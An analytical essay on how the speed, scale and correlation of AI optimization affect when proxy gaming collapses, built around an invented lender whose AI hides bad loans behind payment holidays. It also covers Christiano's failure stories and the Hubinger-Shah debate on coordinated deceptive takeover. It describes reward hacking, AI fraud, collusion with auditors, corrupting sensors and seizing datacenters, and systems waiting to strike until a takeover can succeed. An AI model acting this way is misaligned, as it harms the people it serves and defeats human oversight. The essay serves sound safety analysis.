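# How the speed, scale and correlation of AI optimization affect when proxy failures collapse and how badly

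## What proxy collapse is, and what speed, scale and correlation mean

Proxy collapse is the point at which an outcome people care about has fallen so far, while the measure used in its place looked good, that nobody can miss or deny the failure any longer. Developers often cannot reward an AI system for the outcome they want, called the true goal, because it takes years to arrive or is hard to count. They instead reward the system for something they can count, called the proxy. A system games the proxy when it raises it in ways that do not serve the true goal, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Divergence is the gap between the performance the proxy indicates and actual performance on the true goal.

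The idea is older than AI. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once authorities used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar form: a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. AI researchers mostly call the problem reward hacking. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), treats padding answers, flattering the user and tampering with the evaluator as ways of exploiting the same gap between the reward and what developers want.

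### When maximizing a proxy does harm

Goodhart's law is too strong as a slogan. Many proxies work well, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the mechanism does not make every proxy harmful, or make more optimization always worse. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks under what conditions maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes, using a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021).

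In that model, the state of the world is a list of *n* numbers, one for each feature that affects true utility, or how good things are. The proxy depends on only *k* of these features, with *k* < *n*. Each feature has a minimum value, and resources are finite, so past some point increasing one feature means decreasing another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if optimization settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score.

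Maximizing an incomplete proxy does not always reduce true utility. Neth gives a toy case with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, where true utility is *x* + *y* and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness, and maximizing it leads to roughly *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total utility of 4.25. A world that started at (3, 3) loses 1.75 units of utility, while one that started at (2, 2) gains 0.25, because beauty reached its minimum of 0 before its loss outweighed the gain in happiness.

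So a further condition has to hold before the proxy does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed one, which Neth calls Compactness, requiring that for any level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. If Compactness holds, optimization can push true utility below any given level, provided the lower bound on some neglected feature is low enough. Neth considers the condition too weak, because the actual lower bounds may be high, and also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below.

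Neth prefers two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every best attainable state keeps at least one neglected feature above its floor, so maximizing the proxy never reaches the best state. Actual Balance is stronger and holds when some neglected feature is above its floor today and every attainable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's. Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had never begun. It is therefore the condition that matters most for collapse, which is a fall from the starting point and not merely a failure to reach the best state. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. The department might reasonably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for more of them, but if it gives up significance altogether, no number of papers makes up for the loss.

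These results describe the long run. Neth says they give no rate of decline and that the effects on true utility may be delayed. True utility may also improve before it declines. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. True utility rises, levels off and then drops.

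An optimizer that stops early enough can therefore do good with a flawed proxy. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on the status quo, while a sufficiently capable one causes catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), further optimization goes from useless to harmful as extreme errors in the proxy become more common relative to extreme successes on the true goal. These results don't predict how long a particular collapse will take or how much damage it will do.

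### A lender and its AI

Suppose a lender has made 10,000 personal loans of $20,000 each, repayable over five years. The lender wants the loans repaid, but five years is a long time to wait for a training signal, so it rewards its AI system for each loan that stays current for 90 days. The system can change loan terms, and it learns that the surest way to keep a weak borrower current is to offer a payment holiday or refinance the loan into a new one with a later first payment. The account stays current, but the borrower is no better able to pay and interest keeps accruing.

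Ordinary accounting rules make this possible. Under the Federal Reserve's 2000 *Uniform Retail-Credit Classification and Account-Management Policy*, examiners should generally classify a consumer loan as substandard once it is 90 days past due. But an account that receives an extension or a deferral shows as current as soon as the lender grants it. The regulators warned that permissive use of such changes can "cloud the true performance" of a portfolio, and told lenders to limit how often they make them. If lenders keep to such a limit, it works rather like a high floor in Neth's model, because it caps how far the system can run down any one borrower.

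Payment holidays are not gaming in themselves, since someone who has lost a job may need three months' grace and then repay in full. Even specialists find it hard to tell helpful extensions from cosmetic ones, as a dispute over commercial property loans shows. Crosignani and Prazad (New York Fed, 2024) found that after the pandemic US banks extended impaired mortgages to avoid writing off capital, and that by the end of 2023 the resulting buildup of loans about to mature equaled 27 percent of bank capital. Glancy disagrees in *Pretend or Amend?* (2026), reporting that large banks extended about half of their maturing loans between 2023 and 2025, much as they had before the pandemic, while asking more borrowers to pay down principal, and that the extended loans went on to perform well. Glancy allows that some weakly capitalized banks may have hidden losses at the margin. Both papers use detailed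 supervisory data on human bankers' decisions, and a lender watching a single 90-day figure is badly placed to tell the two kinds of extension apart any better.

Suppose the invented lender's system reschedules 100 bad loans a month. After a year, nearly every account still shows as current, but 1,200 loans with a face value of $24 million are bad. This gap between the recorded and actual state of the loans is the divergence. Collapse comes by month 20, when the early payment holidays have run out, refinanced borrowers are defaulting faster than the system can reschedule their loans, and the cash coming in no longer covers what the lender owes. The collapse lag is the calendar time from the start of the gaming to collapse, here 20 months.

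Severity is the damage done before and during the collapse. It includes the principal the lender loses and the interest that struggling borrowers paid for nothing. It also includes new loans the lender made to similar people because its record looked good. Some of this damage can be undone if borrowers resume payments on terms they can meet, but a borrower's bankruptcy mostly cannot.

The lender could have found out earlier if an auditor had checked fifty refinanced accounts, borrowers had complained, or a loan officer had noticed the same names recurring. If any of these had worked, the gaming would have ended while losses were small, without a collapse. But they all depend on someone looking in the right place and being taken seriously, and some checks rely on the proxy itself. The Federal Reserve policy calls loan-by-loan review of retail portfolios "inefficient and burdensome" and directs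 examiners chiefly to borrowers' repayment performance, the record the system has learned to keep clean.

Collapse exposes a proxy failure that audits and complaints have failed to expose, even if nobody is diligent. But it does so by causing damage, so it matters a great deal how long the collapse takes to arrive and how much has been lost by then.

### Four variables that are easy to confuse

At least four different things could be going on when AI makes such failures "faster and bigger". We can separate them in the lender example by changing one at a time.

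**Optimization speed** is how much divergence a system can produce per unit of calendar time. If the lender with the same 10,000 loans installs a faster system that reschedules 400 bad loans a month instead of 100, it reaches 1,200 bad loans in three months instead of twelve. The loans are no shorter, and the faster system doesn't change the outcome delay, which is the time it takes to find out whether the lender got what it wanted. That delay depends on the borrowers, and a family that would have run out of savings in month 14 still does.

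**Scale** is how many decisions, people or institutions the systems act on. If the original system handled 100,000 loans, still working through one in a hundred each month, there would be ten times as many bad loans at every date and ten times as much money lost. The share of loans that had gone bad would be unchanged, so an auditor who sampled fifty accounts would have about the same chance of finding a bad one, but ten times as many borrowers could complain. Neth makes the general point that proxy failure matters much more in an AI system that operates across the planet than in a single person.

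**Correlation** is the degree to which different systems err in the same direction at the same time. Suppose there are a thousand lenders, each the size of the first, and any given model has a 5 percent chance of learning the payment-holiday trick. If each lender trains its own model independently, about 50 of the models will learn it, and the number will rarely fall outside 35 to 65. If all the lenders license the same model, there is a 95 percent chance that none of them is affected and a 5 percent chance that all of them are. Correlation leaves the average at 50 affected lenders but makes the failures happen together.

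Engineers call this common cause failure. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines it as the failure of several otherwise independent items from a single cause, and notes that it makes redundancy less effective. A borrower who leaves one lender for another gains little if both use the same model. Most real cases will fall between fully independent and fully shared failure, since lenders that share a model can still differ in their customers and settings.

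**Tight coupling** is a state in which a failure in one part reaches others before anyone can step in. Suppose the thousand lenders have separate models again, only one of them is gaming its proxy, and they all borrow overnight from the same bank. When that lender's losses come to light, the bank becomes alarmed and by morning refuses to renew credit to any of them, so 999 lenders with sound loans cannot pay their bills. If the bank had owed them six months' notice, the lenders would still have been connected, but they would have had time to show that their loans were sound or find money elsewhere. Coupling is tight when slack and delay are missing, and *Normal Accidents*, by the sociologist Perrow, includes both in its list of features.

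Correlation and coupling can each exist without the other. The lenders on a shared model fail together because they all hold the same kind of bad loan, even if they owe nothing to one another or to a common creditor. NYU Stern's V-Lab, which publishes measures of financial risk, says that institutions with similar leveraged positions can fail simultaneously and that "no direct connection is required." The lenders with a common funder share no error, but they fail together because one of them brings down the rest.

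Financial regulators already use this distinction. *AI and Systemic Risk* (ESRB, 2025), by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors financial stability, lists common exposure and interconnectedness as separate sources of danger. It says that common exposures arise both with and without interconnectedness. It also lists the uniformity of AI models separately from their speed.

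Contagion and common exposure can even move in opposite directions. Hałaj and Hipp (2024), in *Decomposing Systemic Risk*, estimated both for Canadian banks and found that contagion between banks peaked around the 2008 crisis and later subsided, while common exposures grew. They conjecture that post-crisis rules on capital and liquidity made individual banks safer but also more alike. The two problems also need different remedies. Longer notice periods from the funding bank might have helped the 999, but lenders that share a flawed model need a variety of models instead.

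### Two views of faster and more uniform AI

On one view, faster optimization makes proxies fail sooner and less badly. A fast optimizer exhausts the range in which its proxy is useful within weeks or months, before much depends on it. The failure is then a warning shot, meaning that it does limited harm and is clear enough that people repair the measure or withdraw the system.

On the other view, the gap between proxy and goal grows unnoticed and then causes a sudden failure. Many similar systems repeat the same error at high speed, years before the outcomes that would reveal it. Because the systems agree with one another, there is no healthy competitor whose results would expose the error. The bad outcomes then appear everywhere at once, and the damage is too great to repair easily.

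## The view that faster optimization exposes gaming sooner

The view that faster AI makes proxies fail early and cheaply has no single canonical defence. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. A faster optimizer reaches the range in which raising the proxy does harm at an earlier date.
2. Systems that act on many people produce enough data to reveal the harm quickly.
3. A failure that comes early comes while fewer people and institutions depend on the system.
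4. Where the systems are copies, whoever finds the fault in one of them knows what to fix in all of them.

If all four are true, the speed and sameness that worry people about AI also keep the damage small. The case can draw on three ideas developed for other purposes: the "fail fast" principle in software engineering, the writer titotal's "Leeroy Jenkins principle", and the argument in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) that aggressive optimization provokes reactions that undermine it.

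### Fail fast and Leeroy Jenkins

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) studied outages at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, and recommended building programs from modules that either work properly or detect the fault, signal it and stop. A module that stops at once does little harm, because a spare can take over within seconds.

In "fail fast", though, "fast" refers to how quickly a fault is detected. Gray's modules fail fast because programmers write them to routinely check their inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Running the same module on a faster processor would not make it more likely to catch a fault. A system that games its proxy passes the check its designers gave it, so it keeps running. The principle is a good reason to want early failures, but it doesn't show that faster optimization will produce them.

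The Leeroy Jenkins principle holds that flawed AI systems trying to seize power would act too soon, fail, and alert people to the danger. Its name comes from a video of an online game in which a player charges into battle while the team is still planning, and gets everyone killed. Suppose a thousand systems each estimate how many years of preparation a takeover needs. The right answer is ten, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The most overconfident system acts first, typically a little under four years in, when it has little chance of succeeding.

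Something similar could hold for proxy gaming. Auditors will probably catch the crudest of many gaming systems first, and will then know what to look for in the others. But this only works if the systems differ. With ten systems instead of a thousand, the first attempt typically comes at around year seven. If all thousand are copies that make the same estimate, there is no overconfident outlier, and the first attempt is as likely to come late as early. That is awkward for the four-premise argument, which relies on copies for its universal fix. The principle also assumes an outcome delay close to zero. A failed takeover is hard to miss, whereas a payment holiday looks like good service. (The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah expects warning shots on other grounds.)

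### Reaching the damaging range sooner

Faster optimization makes a proxy diverge from its goal sooner, almost by definition. After one month, an auditor who samples 50 of the invented lender's 10,000 accounts has about a 40 percent chance of drawing a bad loan if the system reschedules 100 a month, and an 87 percent chance if it reschedules 400. If the auditor can recognize a bad loan on sight, the faster system gets caught sooner.

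Speed helps much less if the gaming is exposed only when borrowers default. A faster system reaches the damaging range sooner, but the outcome delay that follows is no shorter, and the system keeps rescheduling loans during that delay.

Trivedi and colleagues' argument suggests a way around the delay. They consider AI systems working among people, institutions and other AI systems that respond to them. A system trained on past data exploits regularities in how others used to behave. This gives the others a reason to change, and the harder the system exploits the regularities, the faster they disappear. Trivedi and colleagues call a system self-undermining when the adjustment that most improves its score on past data lowers its score in actual use. The adjustment would help if everyone else kept behaving the same way, but it also provokes reactions. If those reactions hurt the system enough,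 they outweigh the direct gain.

For proxy gaming, this would mean that the proxy starts to fall, so a developer could see the problem without waiting for the true outcome. In one of the paper's imagined cases, three restaurant-booking systems learn to make phantom reservations, the restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without a table at restaurants that are fully booked but half empty. The true outcome becomes visible within a single evening. In another case, radiologists who work with an AI system gradually lose the skill to catch its mistakes, while the system learns from their confirmations. That could go on for years, because the people best placed to notice the missed diagnoses are losing the ability to do so.

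The result also requires other people's reactions to hurt the system, but at the invented lender they help it. Once borrowers learn that they can get a payment holiday if they have trouble paying, more of them ask for one, and the 90-day figure improves. Gaming that pleases the people it affects doesn't undermine itself, at least not soon. Trivedi and colleagues worry that these reactions will tip markets and institutions into worse arrangements that are hard to leave, but they don't claim that the reactions expose gaming earlier.

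### How much scale shortens detection

Suppose 2 percent of loans default under a lender's old methods and 3 percent under the AI. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard formula for the number of cases needed in each of two groups to detect such a difference:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two default rates and *p̄* is their average. The number 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number 0.842 corresponds to 80 percent power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With rates of 2 and 3 percent, *n* is about 3,800 loans in each group.

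A lender that makes 10 loans a day needs a little over a year to make 3,800. A thousand such lenders make 10,000 a day, enough to fill both groups in under a day. The advantage matters more for subtler harm. Detecting a rise from 2 to 2.5 percent takes about 13,800 loans per group, which is nearly four years of lending for the single lender and a day and a half for the thousand.

But the lenders still have to wait for the loans to default. If the extra defaults appear 14 months after a loan is made, the single lender finds out after about 26 months and the thousand lenders after 14. Having a thousand times as many lenders is useful, but it only cuts the wait roughly in half. Medicine has the same limit. Hickey and colleagues describe the Arterial Revascularization Trial, which began in 2004 and compared ten-year survival after two kinds of heart bypass. It needed 2,928 patients. More hospitals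 could have enrolled them faster, but measuring ten-year survival would still have taken at least ten years.

Whether scale has helped also depends on the alternative. If a thousand lenders are going to use the AI anyway, pooling their records means they make about 4.3 million loans before finding out, instead of about 8 million. If one lender would otherwise try the system alone, it would make only about 8,000 loans before finding out.

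Pooling works best when the lenders all err in the same way. Suppose a thousand lenders train separate models and about fifty of the models learn the payment-holiday trick from the earlier example. If defaults rise from 2 to 3 percent at those fifty lenders, the average across all thousand rises only to 2.05 percent. Detecting that takes about 1.2 million loans in each group, or four months of lending by all thousand lenders. If they all license the same faulty model, less than a day's lending is enough.

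The American subprime mortgage market gives some idea of how this works. Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2007), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, analyzed a database covering about half of all US subprime mortgages. After adjusting for the characteristics of loans and borrowers and for later changes in house prices, they found that loan quality fell every year from 2001 to 2007. The same regression already showed the decline when run only on data to the end of 2005. The database held 6.6 million loans by then, which was enough to detect the decline, but rapidly rising house prices between 2003 and 2005 hid how risky the loans were. The firms that packaged the loans for sale seem to have noticed some of the risk, because they charged steadily more for loans that were large relative to the value of the house.

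### When every lender uses the same AI

This view is most vulnerable because the detection arithmetic needs two groups, one with the AI and one without. If every lender uses the same AI, none of the 10,000 loans a day shows what would have happened without it. The lenders can measure their 3 percent default rate very precisely and still not know that it would otherwise have been 2 percent. They may reasonably blame interest rates or unemployment, and more data won't correct them. Hickey and colleagues make a similar point about studies that use large medical registries without random assignment, in which the samples are usually large enough but other differences between the groups can bias the result.

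One reply is to compare the AI's loans with past records. This takes little effort and works as long as little else has changed, but an unadjusted comparison can mislead. The subprime loans of 2001 had some of the highest delinquency rates in Demyanyk and Van Hemert's data, so loans from the next few years looked like an improvement. Adjusting for that year's high interest rates, low credit scores and slow growth in house prices showed that 2001 was the best year in the data.

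Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, show how a model fitted to past loans can fail when lenders change their behavior. They fitted a model of default to subprime loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold relatively few of their loans to investors. The model predicted too few defaults among loans made from 2001 onwards, and its errors grew as lenders sold more. Rajan and colleagues argue that a lender planning to sell a loan has little reason to learn things the buyer can't verify, such as whether the borrower is about to lose a job. Borrowers with a given credit score therefore became more likely to default. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to part of the earlier period and tested it on loans from 1999 and 2000, and its errors averaged about zero.

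This makes old records less reliable for forecasting defaults under a new AI system. They are more useful for detecting change, since defaults above the old model's predictions are a sign that conditions are different. The excess doesn't identify the cause, however. When Rajan and colleagues updated their model on a rolling basis and allowed for house prices, about half of the error remained. The excess also appears only after borrowers have defaulted.

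Another reply relies on **staggered adoption**. Lenders are unlikely to install the AI on the same day, so for a while researchers can compare early adopters with the rest. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in defaults among adopters with the change among lenders that have yet to adopt. It assumes that defaults in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that the method doesn't work for periods in which everyone has adopted, because no comparison group is left. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) gives an example with three regions and four periods. The last region adopts in the fourth period, and from then on researchers cannot estimate the effect in any region.

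How much this matters depends on what the AI does. If it only approves loans, researchers can compare loans that adopters and non-adopters made in the same month and follow them for years, even after every lender has switched. If it also manages existing loans, as the invented lender's system does, each new adopter puts its old loans under the AI, and they can no longer serve as a comparison. Adoption across lenders then has to take longer than the outcome delay, or no comparison group will be left when the defaults occur.

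Late adopters can also be a poor comparison group if they see the change coming. A lender might get rid of its weakest loans before it installs the AI. *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) notes that a group that never adopts may be the more reliable comparison in such cases, and cites an application in which some late adopters changed their behavior to delay a policy.

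The best reply is therefore to keep a randomly chosen **held-out group** of loans away from the AI. Scale fills this group much faster. If a thousand lenders each hold out one loan in a hundred, they add 100 loans a day between them and have 3,800 in 38 days. A single lender holding out the same share would need about 104 years.

Someone has to set up the held-out group before the old way of lending disappears, and lenders have to keep paying loan officers to run it. A lender that skips the held-out group saves money and still learns from other lenders' groups. The separation between groups can also break down. In the bypass trial, 16.4 percent of the patients assigned to one of the operations did not get it, and loan officers could just as easily consult the AI about loans they are supposed to handle themselves. Even a perfect held-out group has to last through the whole outcome delay, and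 comparisons with it will miss any harm the AI also does to held-out borrowers, for example by pushing up house prices for everyone.

A lender could try to shorten the wait by watching an earlier indicator, such as cash received, which may well catch payment holidays. But this indicator is also a proxy, and if the lender starts rewarding the AI for it, the same problem begins again.

### Failing while few people depend on the system

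Early failures do less damage only if dependence on the system grows more slowly than the evidence against it. Suppose ten lenders start with the AI and the number doubles every six months. About 50 lenders depend on it after 14 months and about 200 after 26, so discovering the failure at 14 months instead of 26 spares about 150 lenders. If a software supplier instead switches all thousand lenders to the AI in a single update, they all depend on it from the first day, and discovering the failure earlier doesn't reduce the number affected.

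Gaming can also speed up adoption. The system's 90-day figures look excellent while the trouble is building, which encourages other lenders to buy it. Meanwhile, Trivedi and colleagues point out that organizations may take months to make changes that AI developers make in days.

Trivedi and colleagues also invoke the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote a 1980 book on the control of technology. By the time a technology's consequences are undeniable, people rely on it and correcting it is expensive. Trivedi and colleagues use this against critics who want to see real failures before changing how AI is built. The dilemma also counts against the hope that failures will come early and do little harm, but only where the outcome delay is long compared with the time adoption takes. Phantom restaurant bookings would annoy people within hours, long before a city relied on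 the booking systems. Five-year loans are much closer to the case Collingridge had in mind.

### Fixing every copy at once

The premise about copies is strongest for AI systems that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can correct or withdraw the model for every user at once. OpenAI did this in 2025 when it rolled back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. Lenders that run their own copies of a model, or have trained them further on their own customers' data, have to install the fix themselves.

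Lenders may be slow to fix a proxy after gaming is exposed. Gray cites a Tandem study in which a high percentage of outages came from known hardware or software bugs. Fixes were available, but the owners had not installed them. They had some reason to wait, because changes carry risks of their own. Gray examined the 166 failures that customers of more than 2,000 Tandem systems reported over seven months. New products with recurring faults caused about a third of them, and maintenance caused about a third of the rest. The Tandem study advised owners to install a software fix only if the bug was causing outages, and otherwise to wait for the next major release. Lenders who followed the same rule would leave a gamed proxy alone until defaults began, because the gaming would cause no outages before then.

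If one lender installed the AI a year before the others, the others see its defaults a year before their own. If they all installed it in the same month, their bad loans mature together and the first lender to fail is only slightly ahead of the rest. The supplier can still correct the model overnight, which will stop new payment holidays, but the correction won't make borrowers who already have one any better able to pay.

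## The view that hidden divergence builds up to one larger collapse

People who hold the opposing view also assume that AI systems will be fast and widely copied. They expect people to catch and fix the crude failures, rely on AI more heavily as a result, and then face a failure that hits many systems at once. The view has no standard formal model and comes mostly from two stories by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and from forum debates about whether similar systems would give any warning before they failed. A well-told story can make an event seem more likely than it is, so it matters which steps are backed by reasons.

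### A correlated automation failure

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) imagines a society that has handed much of its work to AI systems, including company management and law enforcement. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company runs off with the money, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources to avoid being shut down. People understand in general terms that something worse could happen, but they can't identify the specific risk, and reducing it is expensive. They may therefore do little until they get a clear warning shot. Christiano adds that if they are good at stopping small failures, "we may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all."

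Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover from what Christiano calls a correlated automation failure, in which many of them fail together. Such a failure begins when a local shock, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, puts a few systems into conditions unlike those in their training data. As these systems fail, they enlarge the disturbance, which pushes more systems outside their training conditions, and those fail too. Frightened people also make mistakes. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could cope unaided unless they had already made a large and perhaps very expensive effort to depend less on the machines.

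The thousand lenders from the earlier example could fail in a similar way. Suppose their AI systems all learned from years of low unemployment, and a flood closes the factories in one region. Borrowers there stop paying. The local lenders' systems have no such pattern in their data, and they refuse nearly all new loans. Shops that depend on credit close and cancel their orders with suppliers in neighboring regions. The suppliers lay off staff, who default on their own loans. These defaults are also unfamiliar to other lenders' systems, which stop lending too.

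Despite its name, this kind of failure depends on tight coupling as well as correlation. The systems share a weakness because they learned from the same calm years, but most of them fail only because earlier failures have changed their surroundings. How far the failures spread depends on how many more each one causes. If each causes half a further failure on average, one initial failure leads to two in total, including the first. If the average is 0.9, it leads to ten. Above one, the spread can continue until no systems are left to fail or someone stops it. A society might move from 0.9 to 1.1 by automating a little more, and the failures that stayed small would look almost the same as before.

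Christiano offers no such numbers. *What failure looks like* does give a reason for the timing, which is that recovery would first become impossible during a period of heightened vulnerability. Christiano presents the cascade only as what the catastrophe "might look like", and says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely.

### Proxy failure without influence-seeking systems

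The second half of *What failure looks like* also relies on something other than proxy gaming. Christiano worries that training will produce systems that seek influence, and that these will score well because scoring well helps them gain it. He worries partly because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while few would match what its developers intended. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Christiano doesn't know how often influence-seeking would appear.

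An influence-seeking system has a reason to behave well while people can still shut it down, and to stop once they can't. The hypothetical lender's AI has no such reason. It grants payment holidays whether or not the lender could survive the defaults. Without influence-seeking, then, nothing delays failures until they are unrecoverable, so some should happen earlier, when people can still recover.

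The aftermath would also be different. Christiano argues that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain and people probably couldn't get rid of them, which he considers the key difference from an ordinary accident. A lender can switch off an AI that games its proxy. The lender may have lost a lot of money, and its staff may have forgotten how to assess borrowers, but the AI won't resist attempts to fix the problem. Christiano sees no clean line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all, but the two call for different forecasts of when failure will happen and how permanent it will be.

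The remark about medium-sized warning shots also applies to proxy gaming, but much depends on what people repair. Suppose an auditor finds that the lender's AI is using payment holidays to hide bad loans. If the lender only limits payment holidays, the AI may switch to refinancing, and the next problem will be harder to find. If the lender instead rewards the AI for the money borrowers repay over five years, it removes most of the incentive to hide bad loans, though it has to wait five years for the signal. In that case, neither the medium-sized failure nor the large one happens. Christiano doesn't show that superficial repairs are more common, and the record of industries that suppress small failures is better evidence on that than any story.

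### Early frauds and a long calm

In 2021 Christiano published a longer story in which the repairs are central. AI systems run factories, manage investments and help design weapons, and their work becomes so complicated that people can judge it only by its results. Some early results turn out to be fake. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which regulators eventually shut down. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the drones can corrupt the communications coming out of it to make everything look fine.

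So far this supports the first view, because people discover the gaming while the damage is limited. They learn that a sloppily trained system "will immediately sell you out" for a good training reward, and they stop deploying such systems.

Developers make sensible repairs. They penalize a system for any fraud that people later uncover, so it learns to avoid fraud that people would eventually recognize. They also audit the auditors and add satellites and other sensors. If someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others can record the tampering.

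These repairs also change which kinds of gaming are worthwhile. A system can gain by corrupting the only camera in a factory, but if there are a hundred cameras, it gains only by fooling all of them. Early systems can't do that, so they behave. A long run without incidents could therefore mean that the systems are doing what people want, or that none of them can yet deceive on the necessary scale.

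In the story, a long calm follows in which people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. Watchdogs still raise alarms, but eventually nobody can tell the real ones from the bogus ones. Some AI auditors report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more skeptical, always report one but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Finally, the systems for detecting problems break down completely, without leaving a trace in any report. Machines disable sensors, seize datacenters and replace the training data with images of good news. They stop or kill the people who would intervene.

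For much of this calm, there may be little hidden damage. People do get beautiful new homes and great products, while they grow more dependent on systems that nobody can check. At the invented lender, by contrast, bad loans pile up from the first month, and a careful auditor can find them. The same auditor would find nothing wrong in a system that is still doing its job well. The view that hidden divergence ends in a large collapse therefore covers two different processes, one in which losses accumulate and one in which only exposure to a future loss does.

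The systems in the story don't have to be copies of one another. When a reader asked whether they were all on the same team, Christiano said no, and imagined them competing constantly in ordinary ways, as the marketing systems of rival restaurant chains would. He took no firm view on whether they would explicitly coordinate, but many of them would do better by their own measures if people were deluded. This suggests that different models can also fail in the same direction because their developers reward them for the same thing, in this case an absence of reported trouble.

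Readers questioned the ending. One asked why a security AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plot against the cameras. Christiano replied that the plot would have to be one that people wouldn't clearly recognize as bad even after hearing all its potential problems. It might, for example, depend on interacting computer systems that people couldn't understand or afford to test. He conceded that this was one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than the default expectation. The researcher Wei Dai thought other failures were likely to come first, such as people losing touch with reality because of heavy AI-powered propaganda.

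Christiano didn't present the story as a central forecast either. It assumes that alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue what people want, is harder than he expected, that society handles AI more competently, and that the outcome is worse. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He thought a likely alternative was that everything would become a mess much earlier, with AI committing widespread fraud and the systems for correcting it breaking down. That failure would come early, as the first view predicts, but would still do considerable damage.

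Speed matters in the story because people can't think of better measures any faster than before. They can automate the production of sensors, but Christiano argues that real improvements depend on people anticipating problems and recognizing good ideas, which is slow. In the story, the world goes from slightly strange to runaway technological change in about three years. Christiano guessed that it would really take between 3 and 30 years, and thought the story would be much scarier if events moved much faster and significantly less scary if they moved much more slowly.

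### Would similar systems give a warning?

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that similar AI systems are likely to fail together or not at all. He expects most advanced systems to be much alike, mainly because training one costs far more than running it, so most organizations will buy or copy an existing system. Those that build their own will imitate a method that already works, since a failed training run is very expensive. Developers will also use existing systems to help build the next ones, and this may pass on the same flaws.

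If so, Hubinger concludes, the systems will be either nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. This makes a warning shot for deception unlikely. If the first advanced system is deceptive and its developers miss it, the copies can coordinate and turn on people at once, when it is too late to recover.

Rohin Shah disagreed on two main points. First, systems that share an algorithm may still differ in their **fine-tuning**, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job, and Shah expected alignment to depend heavily on it. Second, he thought Hubinger was assuming a sudden jump, in which a group of systems goes from barely being able to deceive anyone to coordinating a takeover, with no clumsy attempts in between. The usual arguments against sudden jumps in a single system's abilities apply just as well to a group.

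Shah listed several ways a warning could come. The systems might be too incompetent to hide what they were doing, or might attempt a deceptive plan and get caught. A system about to be replaced might try a plan it knew was unlikely to work. A person or another AI might convincingly demonstrate the problem. Shah thought similarity between systems made only a demonstration by another AI less likely.

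Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Once a system is general enough to do every job, fine-tuning determines which job it does and probably doesn't change whether it is aligned. Hubinger also didn't think the argument required a jump. A lone deceptive system might act too early in case a rival acted first or its developers replaced it with a system that had different goals. Copies with the same goals don't have that reason to hurry and can wait for the best moment.

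Shah asked why misaligned systems would share the same goals. Besides copying, Hubinger pointed to training, which would tend to favor the same simple proxies each time. Shah also noted that if people can learn from failures and correct them, later systems won't resemble earlier ones. Hubinger expected many organizations to keep copying methods even after others had shown those methods to be unsafe.

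The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defended Hubinger by separating three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve gradually. But if AI systems could deceive people and judge their chances before they were able to take over, the first attempt would still succeed, because no system would try until it was ready. Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny, in which the crew's discontent may grow slowly but the captain gets no warning if the sailors are sensible enough to keep quiet until they can win.

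Shah accepted that there might be no failed takeover before a successful one, but didn't think this ruled out smaller deceptions. For example, an AI might trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money. Kokotajlo thought a system would often avoid this, since the company would retaliate or shut it down. Shah replied that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that people never deceive one another until they can take over the world.

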